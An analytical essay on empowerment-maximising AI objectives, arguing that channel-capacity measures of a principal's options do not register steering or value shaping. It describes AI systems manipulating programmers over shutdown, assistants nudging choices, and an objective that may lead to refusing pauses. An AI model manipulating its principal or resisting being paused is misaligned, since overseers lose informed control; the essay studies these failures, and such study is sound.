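# Manipulation of the Principal by AI Systems Built to Preserve the Principal's Options

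## What does it mean for an AI to preserve its principal's options?

When an AI system acts on someone's behalf, its principal is the person it serves, who should be able to correct it. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal is anyone who delegates a task to an agent. Most attempts to make such a system safe start from the principal's wishes, which someone has to spell out or the system has to infer. A smaller group of proposals instead gives the system an option-preserving objective, a goal that scores how much the principal could bring about, whatever the principal wants. An assistant robot with this objective would clear a blocked hallway without guessing which room the person is heading for.

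### Corrigibility and the problem of manipulation

These proposals overlap with work on corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets its principal correct, redirect or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. The paper lists manipulation separately from resisting shutdown. Later definitions also address manipulation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), for example, describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately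 influencing them".

A small model shows why the second requirement does not follow from the first. The system acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its ordinary plan is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance of a press, while a plan that includes talking the programmers out of pressing the button is worth 9 and cuts that chance to 10%. If shutting down pays 0, the honest plan yields 5 on average and the manipulative one 8.1. If shutting down pays 100, the honest plan yields 55, while a plan worth 9 that frightens the programmers into pressing the button 90% of the time yields 90.9. Soares and colleagues proved that, given a manipulative action of either kind, some shutdown payoff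 is low enough, or high enough, to make the system prefer it. In both cases the system shuts down if somebody presses the button, but it has a reason to influence whether they do.

Soares and colleagues thought that subtracting a penalty for manipulation was an unpromising fix, because a system that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs has an incentive to look for ways to cause them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They wanted a system that would never start that search, but none of the utility functions they tried met all their conditions.

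### Why leave the principal's values out?

Another response is to have the system learn what the principal values. The standard formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine work towards a common reward that only the human knows, and the machine infers the reward from what the human does. The machine is supposed to obey an order to shut down because the order is evidence that shutting down is the better course. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which this fails. If the programmers have made an error in the model of the reward, the machine may no longer treat the order as useful information, and then it has no incentive to follow it. This is a serious weakness because much of the purpose of a shutdown order is to guard against programmer error.

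People also make assistance games difficult. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists three reasons: people act suboptimally, they may not know their own goals, and their preferences change. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that an assistance game assumes that a true utility function exists and that the machine can identify it. Their working hypothesis is that a system could be safe and useful without any beliefs about people's actual goals. It would need models of how people behave given different possible goals and how the world responds. Nayebi (2026) similarly argues for corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than a specification of everything humans value.

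*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) uses the example of a robot that operates four doors to show the effect of wrongly guessing a person's goal. If the robot infers the goal, it may open door B when the person wants C. If it instead tries to increase the number of places the person can reach, it opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the doorway is too small for the person, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

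The comparison also covered a simulated grid, where heavy blocks hem a person in and the robot can move them. When the person was boxed in at the centre and the goal-inferring robot considered only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it succeeded in every trial, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when it treated every square as a candidate. In the failures, the robot had pushed a block onto the real goal, and the person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the robot nothing further to learn from. The robot that maximised the person's options succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average.

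That is decent evidence that ignoring a person's goals can work better than guessing them badly. But the simulated person walks greedily towards a goal that the robot cannot change, so the test only covers help in reaching that goal.

### Counting options in bits

An option-preserving objective requires a numerical measure of how open the principal's options are. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv based a measure of options on information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication lines. Counting the available actions is a poor alternative because two actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to several.

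The first ingredient is mutual information, which is how much an observer learns, on average, about one thing by seeing another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let A be the action a person takes and S' the state of the world afterwards. An observer who has not watched the person act is uncertain about A. Seeing S' can reduce that uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information I(A; S'). It is zero when the person's action makes no difference to the probability of any outcome.

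Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who does the same thing every day conveys nothing by doing it, because the observer had no uncertainty to begin with. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S')

Empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world. The channel is the set of probabilities with which each action leads to each later state. Its capacity is the maximum mutual information between actions and later states across all possible probability distributions p(a) over the actions, with the channel held fixed.

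Suppose a corridor has four doors, each of which opens reliably onto a different room. If the person picks all four equally often, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty about the choice, and seeing the room removes all of it, so the empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. Locking two of the doors leaves two rooms within reach and lowers the empowerment to log2 2 = 1 bit. (Counting "still in the corridor" as a separate outcome would raise the figures to log2 5 and log2 3, about 2.32 and 1.58 bits, but the lock would still lower the empowerment.) *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) also gives 2 bits for an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid, because its four dependable moves lead to four distinct positions. The paper states the general rule that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number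 of distinguishable states within reach.

Noise lowers the figure even when every door still opens. If faulty wiring makes each handle equally likely to open its own door or the next one along, with the last handle wrapping round to the first door, all four rooms remain reachable, but the capacity is 1 bit, the same as with two locks. The person can do no better than to use only the first and third handles, which lead to non-overlapping pairs of rooms. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to mend the wiring as well as to remove the locks. A large part of the measure's appeal is that it depends on how reliably the person can control the outcome, not on how many outcomes could happen by accident.

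What counts as a distinct outcome also matters. Klyubin and colleagues defined outcomes by what the agent's sensors can detect. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as the same outcome for an agent that senses only which page is showing, but as different outcomes for an agent that also feels its hands move.

Empowerment does not depend on how often the person actually chooses each option. Suppose the person in the corridor takes the first door half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth each. The mutual information under those habits is 1.75 bits, but the empowerment is still 2 bits, because it is the maximum over all the ways the person might choose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states explicitly that the distribution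 attaining the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict what the human will do. The definition contains no variable for the human's goal.

### From an agent's own options to someone else's

The original measure guided an agent towards more options for itself, and did not involve assistants. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single utility function that could serve any organism, and they thought several familiar ones were special cases of it. More sugar around a bacterium means a longer life and more places to go. Higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They were encouraged by the board game Othello, where players made a strategic breakthrough when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. To define the measure, they imagined an agent with "free will" that can carry out any sequence of actions, and worked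 out how much of that sequence could show up in its sensors afterwards.

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed three capacities to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which told robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. All three laws depend on words such as "harm" that a robot cannot readily interpret. The first capacity, the robot's own empowerment, stands in for self-preservation. Maintaining the second, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, keeps the robot within the human's influence, roughly as obedience would. The third, human empowerment, matters most for option-preserving objectives, and the robot acts to maintain or raise it.

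In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the way and stops the beam, so a robot that maximises that empowerment moves there. It does this only when the person is close enough to pass, and it does not estimate whether the person wants to.

Salge and Polani caution that the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and that the senses included in that model determine which abilities the robot protects. The robot also needs a time horizon. If it looks a few seconds ahead, it can stop someone falling into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to account for restrictions that reduce freedom now and bring benefits later, as environmental laws do. Salge and Polani offered the scheme as a heuristic and said it was not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

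In a second experiment, Du and colleagues tested the scheme with real people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft while a computer shared the controls. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so they rewarded the computer for a stand-in, the variance of the states the craft could end up in. The computer learned to steady the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

Empowerment had been one heuristic among three, but *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose sole overriding objective is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them. Empowerment here means more than channel capacity, and covers the principal's ability to understand and change the system's architecture, goals and actions, along with their consequences. The paper is a research plan without experimental results. One of the training methods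 it suggests uses a reward based on a formal measure of corrigibility that Harms drafted in 2024.

The paper gives examples of what this aim would require. A household system that notices an open refrigerator closes the door and tells the principal, because spoiled food can't be recovered, whereas anyone who wanted the food warm can still warm it later. If the principal orders the system to throw out everything in the pantry and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, it has failed, because it put another aim ahead of the principal's control. Potham and Harms also require the system to accept shutdown and changes to its goals without resistance, deception or manipulation. They hope that an AI whose only aim is the principal's power would have no motive for any of these.

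Whether that hope is sound depends on what "power" measures. In the grid and the laser scenario, the robot could move only itself or some blocks, so the person's range of options was nearly all it could affect. An assistant that talks can also affect which option the person chooses. In the corridor with the four doors, it could describe the rooms, recommend one, and mention the others late or not at all. All four doors would still open, so the principal's empowerment would still be 2 bits, but it would be unclear whether the principal or the assistant had decided which door to take.

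## How can an AI steer a choice without closing any option?

In the corridor with four doors, an assistant can make the person's choice irrelevant, change which door the person picks, or change what the person wants from a room.

Override is influence that stops a person's action from deciding the outcome. Suppose the assistant controls the motors behind the doors and opens the second door whichever handle the person turns. The person may not notice anything odd on a first visit, but their choice of handle has no effect on where they end up.

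Choice steering influences which option a person picks without changing the person's values. For example, someone who wants a quiet place to read can open any of four doors. The assistant says that the second room has a good armchair but doesn't mention the busy road outside its window, and the person chooses that room.

Value shaping changes what the person wants. Over several weeks, the assistant praises company and games until the person no longer cares much for reading and picks the second room because people play cards there. All four handles still work, and the choice fits the person's wishes, but the assistant helped shape those wishes.

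A measure of open options can detect one of these kinds of influence and miss the other two, so each measure needs a separate test for each kind.

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts how someone reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. His description covers choice steering and value shaping but not override. Ordinary usage is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts Joel Rudinow's example of a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him and asks the ward to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to grant the officer's request. The man has steered the officer's choice by deceiving him. Most people would say that he manipulated the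 psychiatrist too, although what he did to her is closer to override because her judgement no longer affects whether he is admitted.

### Ways to steer

Framing changes how an option is described without changing the facts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Order can matter too, and a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put some dish at eye level.

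An AI can steer a choice without saying anything false by selecting which facts to present. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. The listener ends up with more true beliefs but probably a worse estimate of the risk.

Leaving an option out is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over users who depend on it for their options, because it can hide results. Suppose the corridor has a fourth door that the person has never heard of. It would open if they tried it, but they have no reason to look for it. Whether that option is open depends on whether the person's ignorance counts as part of the situation or as part of how they choose.

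Complaints about value shaping are older than AI. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared the consumer to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Other writers have replied that advertising rarely has that much power.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have a more specific incentive to shape users' values. If the system's reward is total engagement over many days, today's post can increase that reward both when the user clicks on it and later, if it makes the user easier to predict or please. The length of time over which the system optimises matters because no single recommendation can make someone addicted.

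The line between steering and value shaping isn't sharp. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody has a clean way to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. The reader who took up cards might have acquired a new taste or only learned that cards suited an existing one.

### A judge who is free to acquit

Even careful, well-informed people can be steered. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who has to convince a perfectly rational judge. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor scores 1 for any conviction. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

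The prosecutor designs the investigation, which means deciding whom to call, what to ask and which forensic tests to run. The law then requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed it. Since her two possible mistakes are equally bad, she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts.)

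Without an investigation she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a flawed one. His best design always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent defendant, it gives "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results on average are:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" | Total |
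|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After the result "guilty", the judge works out the probability of guilt by Bayes's rule:

P(guilty | result "guilty") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict. When the result is "innocent", she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. She convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

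The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases, because a rational person's beliefs after the possible results must average out to the belief held beforehand, here 30%. If q is the share of cases that end in conviction, and each conviction needs at least a 50% belief in guilt, then 0.5q can't exceed 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6. He reaches this limit by leaving the judge certain of innocence in every acquittal and only 50% sure of guilt in every conviction.

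The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She gives the right verdict in 70 cases, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without any investigation, and a perfect investigation would have made her right every time. Knowing what the prosecutor wants doesn't help her, because she already allows for his design when she interprets the result. She could still ignore the result and acquit, but on average she would do no better.

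A stricter standard of proof would limit the prosecutor. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the same reasoning would cap convictions at 0.3/0.9, or one case in three, and nine in ten of those convicted would be guilty. A second investigation by someone else could also help.

Kamenica and Gentzkow don't let the prosecutor pay the judge or change what she cares about, so he can only steer her choice. They also show more generally that a person who controls the information can gain if the other party would not already do what he wants and a slight change in belief would not alter their action.

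An assistant that favours one of the user's options, and decides which sources to search and which experts to consult, is in much the same position as the prosecutor. But the prosecutor commits himself to a design and must report whatever the result is, whereas an assistant might look at ten results and report only three, and its user seldom knows how it searched. The assistant would have more room to steer than the prosecutor has if the user takes its answer at face value. A wary user might discount the answer and be harder to steer.

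### A default in a pension plan

Real people can be much easier to steer than the judge. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment. They could change the rate or the fund at any time, with the same options as everyone else.

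Madrian and Shea compared people who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Only 37% of those who joined in the year before the change took part in the plan, compared with 86% of those who joined in the year after it. About 61% of the later group had the default arrangement, contributing 3% of pay, all of it to the money market fund, compared with 1% of the earlier group.

The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but earlier access seemed to explain very little of the difference. Among employees without automatic enrolment, participation after 15 to 27 months was 48.7% for those who had waited the full year and 49.4% for those who could join sooner.

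The default also seems to have reduced what some people saved. Madrian and Shea calculated that if it had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the later group would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%. So about one employee in eight was probably contributing 3% instead of another rate they would have chosen themselves. Before the change, most participants had chosen 6% or more.

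Madrian and Shea attributed these results partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice. When an AI assistant fills in an option beforehand, the user could easily keep it for the same two reasons.

The long-run effect on savings looks much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the savings rate, or both. It estimated that automatic enrolment raised net saving by 0.6% of income. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who left a firm cashed out 42% of their balances.

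This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which measured who was in the plan and at what rate during the first months. But it does suggest that a large effect on a first choice can shrink if people have years to revise it, which someone who has agreed to an operation doesn't have.

### When is influence manipulative?

It isn't obvious whether the company manipulated its employees. Nudges steer people by changing the setting of a decision, without forcing them. Their defenders sometimes argue that deliberately choosing a form's default or the first item on a list isn't manipulation, because a form must have some default and a list must start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. An assistant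 likewise can't avoid mentioning one of the rooms first, but how it decides which may still matter.

Many philosophers have described manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. But everyday manipulation rarely bypasses reason. Someone who exaggerates a plan's advantages, or makes a friend feel guilty about refusing, relies on the other person to think about what they have heard. A looser definition counts any non-rational influence, but that includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Neither definition fits the prosecutor, whose scheme works only if the judge reasons correctly.

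In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider hidden influence its distinctive feature, which gives a plausible reason to treat some nudges differently from others. They think putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside the customer's awareness and relies on a bias, while a nutrition label is not. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified.

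Open pressure is a problem for this definition. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, yet many people would call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, and say that manipulation succeeds only if its target is unaware of it. That is hard to believe about nagging, which works because the parent notices it.

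Trickery is a third candidate. On this view, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago does this to Othello, and so does the person with the plane-crash stories, who says nothing false but draws attention to a rare danger. Emotional blackmail doesn't fit as well. If a man says openly that he will end a friendship unless he gets his way, and means it, his friend may have no false beliefs and good reason to be upset. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, but misdirection needn't involve any pressure. Others count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, or doubt that any single definition will work.

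The prosecutor is not clearly a manipulator on any of these accounts, because he hides nothing and the judge's 50% belief is exactly what the evidence supports. But he gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would, and a rule that forbade only manipulation, in any of these senses, would allow an AI system to influence its principal in the same way.

### Definitions for machines

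Definitions of manipulation written for people also tend to assume that the manipulator has a mind. Carroll and colleagues were interested in systems that manipulate without their designers intending it, and sorted the existing definitions by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's action through the person's state to the reward. The recommender that gets more reward when users are more predictable has such a path. But a system may never learn to exploit the incentive, and manipulation can also arise without one, since a language model may pick up manipulative phrases by imitating its training text.

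Intent is meant to separate accidents from deliberate patterns. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this doesn't imply consciousness. A system that tries something manipulative once while exploring at random would lack intent. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and some troubling systems may not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different screens and notifications and keeps those that raise purchases or time on the platform. The algorithm could settle on designs that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though it has no plan for how they affect people.

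Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion when people know about it and agree to it, and coercion when people know about it and don't agree. By that definition, the nagging teenager would be coercing the parent, which seems too strong. With AI, it is also hard to decide what a person has to know for influence to count as open. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender ranks posts, and even its engineers understand only part of it, so a demanding standard would make almost all of its influence covert.

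Defining manipulation by harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison is difficult because people also change their minds without a machine's influence, often for the better. Even with an agreed comparison, some cases would be hard to classify, such as a savings default that makes someone richer without their having thought about it. Leaving harm out can make the definition too broad. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a tutoring program that puts mathematics exercises in the order that teaches best, even though the student may have asked for that.

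*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes process harm, the harm of being treated this way, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. In the paper's experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds. The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that frightened someone into choosing a good pension would do process harm, but the prohibition probably wouldn't cover it.

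Other definitions differ on what has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective that is itself hidden from the user.

The difference matters for an assistant with an option-preserving objective. Even if its designers published that objective in full, the assistant might still list the rooms in an order that determines which door most people take. The user would know the objective but not realise how the order had affected their choice, so this could be manipulation by the broader definition but not by the narrower one. Empowerment would be the same under either definition, because it doesn't depend on what the user understood when choosing.

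## Why does channel capacity not register steering?

Suppose the assistant in the corridor praises the first room so well that, in 100 visits, the person now takes the first door 97 times and each of the other three doors once. All four handles still work. The person's empowerment is still 2 bits, as it was before the conversation.

The reason is easier to see with the mutual information written out in full:

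I(A; S') = Σ_a p(a) Σ_s' P(s'|a) log2 [P(s'|a) / P(s')]

The person's habits enter only through p(a), and P(s'|a) is the channel. Together these determine P(s'), how often each state occurs overall. Taking the maximum over p(a) removes the habits, so capacity depends only on the channel.

Let m be what the assistant says, and π(a|m) the probability that the person takes action a after hearing it. If talking doesn't alter what the handles do, then P(s'|a, m) equals P(s'|a) for every action and state, and the capacity is the same for every m. The person's policy π doesn't appear in the calculation. The assistant could raise the chance that the person chooses the first door to 30% or to 100%, by honest advice or by lying, and the score would stay at 2 bits. Value shaping also changes π without changing what the handles do, so it doesn't affect the score either.

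Empowerment still doesn't register steering when the person can react to events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which the maximum covers every policy that responds to what has happened so far. Some of those policies obey the assistant and others ignore it, so a person who believes everything the assistant says gets the same score as one who believes nothing. Heitzig and Potham make a related point that their own measure of power falls as a person becomes less rational, whereas empowerment in effect assumes someone fully rational. The behaviour that attains the maximum is usually quite random, and they say it "has no real use".

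Salge and colleagues deliberately left out actual behaviour because they wanted to know which states are good to be in. They assumed a controller "not bound to a particular behaviour strategy". This seems harmless when an agent scores its own future, since it has little to gain from manipulating itself. But an assistant that scores someone else's future can influence that person's choice, which the formula leaves out.

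The omission has some justification, though. If three of the rooms were on fire and the assistant said so, the person would also take the remaining door almost every time. A score that fell whenever someone's choices became more predictable would penalize that warning. Capacity avoids this problem, but only by treating the warning and the sales talk alike.

Taking the maximum over p(a) is a mathematical form of the "free will" that Klyubin and colleagues imagined for their agent. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that everyday ideas of empowerment rest on a similar intuition that a person's will has no prior cause. People call someone manipulated when they trace that person's action back to somebody else's will. But desires do have causes, and a persuasive AI can be one of them. Byrnes also doubts that manipulation has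 any precise definition that would help in building safe AI. The argument against capacity doesn't depend on this doubt, because it follows from the formula.

### Override changes the channel

Override and steering can get very different scores even when a person ends up in each room as often under one as under the other. In a corridor with override, the assistant's motors might open the first door on 96% of visits, whichever handle the person turns, and let the handles work normally on the other 4%. A person who turns all four handles equally often would then end up in the first room on 97% of visits (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.25) and in each of the others on 1%, the same as with the sales talk.

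| | Visits ending in the first room | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 25% | 2 bits |
| The assistant talks the person into the first door | 97% | 2 bits |
| Motors open the first door on 96% of visits, whatever the handle | 97% | 0.06 bits |

The last figure is low because the handle matters on only one visit in 25. Most visits end in the first room anyway, so the first handle conveys almost nothing, and the best a person could do is choose among the other three. That gives 0.04 × log2 3, or about 0.06 bits. An observer who saw only the rooms couldn't tell the second case from the third.

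Whether advice counts as steering or override can depend on how the model is set up. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the person's intended action takes effect with probability 1 − ε, and the advised action replaces it with probability ε. The intended action doesn't depend on the message. In a model like this, greater reliance on advice weakens the link between what people intend and what happens, much as the motors do. The main model leaves out the case in which someone hears the message, thinks about it and forms a new intention, which is probably how most persuasion works.

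Someone who follows an assistant's directions without much thought could fit either description. Their empowerment in the corridor is 2 bits if the model represents obeying as their own action, but could be 0.06 bits if it represents obeying as a replacement for their action. The definition of capacity doesn't determine which representation is right.

### Estimates used in practice

Real systems rarely compute channel capacity exactly, and the usual approximations don't register steering either. Du and colleagues call the p(a) in the maximisation a "probing" distribution and say that it "never generates the behavior directly". In their grid experiment, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements in which the person and the blocks ended up. In the robot's model, the person could step onto any free neighbouring square. The variance in the spacecraft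 experiment came from 10 random flights simulated from each state. Talking the person into a particular route or landing site would not change either number at a given state.

The spacecraft measure adapts a shortcut from Salge and colleagues, who tried random sequences of actions in a block world and counted the distinct states these reached. They used random sequences only to find out which states were reachable. Sampling the person's real behaviour instead would make the count sensitive to steering, but only through sampling error, which more data would remove. By their formula, the expected count after 20 observed visits to the corridor under the 97% pattern would be about 1.5 rooms, which gives an estimate of 0.6 bits. After 500 visits, the estimate would be back at almost 2 bits.

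More sophisticated estimators have the same gap. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats actions as small disturbances to a physical system and keeps only the linear part of the response. It assumes the probing policy is Gaussian and divides a fixed budget of effort among the directions in which actions have an effect. The estimate depends on how the system responds to actions and does not account for which actions the person is inclined to take.

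An assistant may also have other goals. Du and colleagues trained theirs on a sum of two terms:

R = R_original + c × (human empowerment)

R_original covers everything apart from the person's options, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. If R_original for the corridor includes a commission for each visit to the first room, talking the person into the first door raises R_original and leaves the empowerment term at 2c. Increasing c makes the assistant more reluctant to lock doors, but no more reluctant to talk the person into choosing one.

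The computer that improved landings in the spacecraft experiment used such a mixture, with a small weight on empowerment. With its help, the 20 human pilots landed 33% of the time on average, compared with 17% when the computer's reward had no empowerment term. They also reported feeling more in control on average, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

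With too much weight on empowerment, the computer tended to override the pilot and hover, even though the objective is supposed to increase the pilot's control. This is probably because the variance of the random flights measures how far the craft can move from its present position, not how much of that movement the pilot controls. So the approximation seems to have missed even override, which an exact calculation can detect if it includes the computer's own policy in the channel, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. The hovering also shows a preference for states with many possible futures, which can give an assistant an incentive to steer.

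### When steering raises the score

So far, steering has left the score unchanged because all four rooms left the same number of options for later. Choices often differ in how many options they leave. A student might be choosing between a general degree, which leaves eight careers open, and a permanent job in the family bakery. If, for simplicity, she can reliably enter any of the eight careers after the degree but can never leave the bakery, her later empowerment is log2 8 = 3 bits with the degree and log2 1 = 0 bits with the job.

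Left to herself, she has a 40% chance of choosing the degree, so her expected later empowerment is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2 bits. An assistant that dwells on the bakery's early mornings could raise that chance to 95%, and her expected empowerment to 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85 bits. The assistant gains 1.65 bits by talking, and would gain just as much if she had wanted to be a baker all her life.

This doesn't contradict the earlier argument. At the start she can reach nine outcomes, so her empowerment over both steps is log2 9, about 3.17 bits, whatever the assistant says. Her actual policy enters only when the assistant forecasts which states she will pass through and adds up the scores of those states:

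expected later empowerment = q × C1 + (1 − q) × C2

Here q is the chance that she takes the first option, and C1 and C2 are her empowerment after each. A message that raises q by Δ is worth Δ × (C1 − C2), so the assistant has a reason to steer whenever C1 and C2 differ and persuasion has no downside for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, but they note that a deployed system would sum them over the states it visits. An assistant that plans ahead to keep its principal's options open would have to do something similar.

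*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022), an essay in favour of building AI that empowers people, describes a simple experiment in which this incentive appeared. In a grid world by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an assistant tried to keep a leader's choices open without knowing the leader's reward. When it planned far enough ahead, it moved aside and let the leader reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because entering would have left the leader with fewer places to go. This assistant could only act physically, but one that could talk might have argued against entering the tunnel while leaving the leader free to do so.

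Cannell accepts that the incentive exists. He writes that using "clever words" to move people towards greater future empowerment would be "fairly low hanging fruit", and expects that any resulting changes to people's minds would serve their long-term interest. Persuading someone not to switch off a useful assistant would be another example. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which uses a different measure of power, lists manipulating people's beliefs and occasionally refusing to be paused among the possible effects of its objective.

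### Can people spend their options?

People value options largely because they can use them, and using one often means giving up others. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) objects that an AI maximising human empowerment would not want people to "cash in" their power for love, beauty or fun, or even to wish to do so. In the student's case, the assistant would serve its objective both by talking her out of the bakery and by making her someone who never cared for baking.

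Cannell replies that over a long enough period, gaining power is a good plan for almost any set of values, so an AI that empowers people now also serves whatever they turn out to want later. For the short term, he would have the AI learn what people want, and probably also how much they discount the future. This might well reduce the pressure to hoard, but it brings back the need to learn the principal's wishes, which option-preserving objectives were meant to avoid.

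He also suggests having the AI maximise people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048. How people used that empowerment afterwards would not affect the AI's objective. Byrnes agrees that this would remove his specific objection, but the AI would still have a reason to steer every choice made before the date. If the student had to decide in 2040 and would still be free to choose among the eight careers in 2048, the assistant would gain the same 1.65 bits by talking her out of the bakery.

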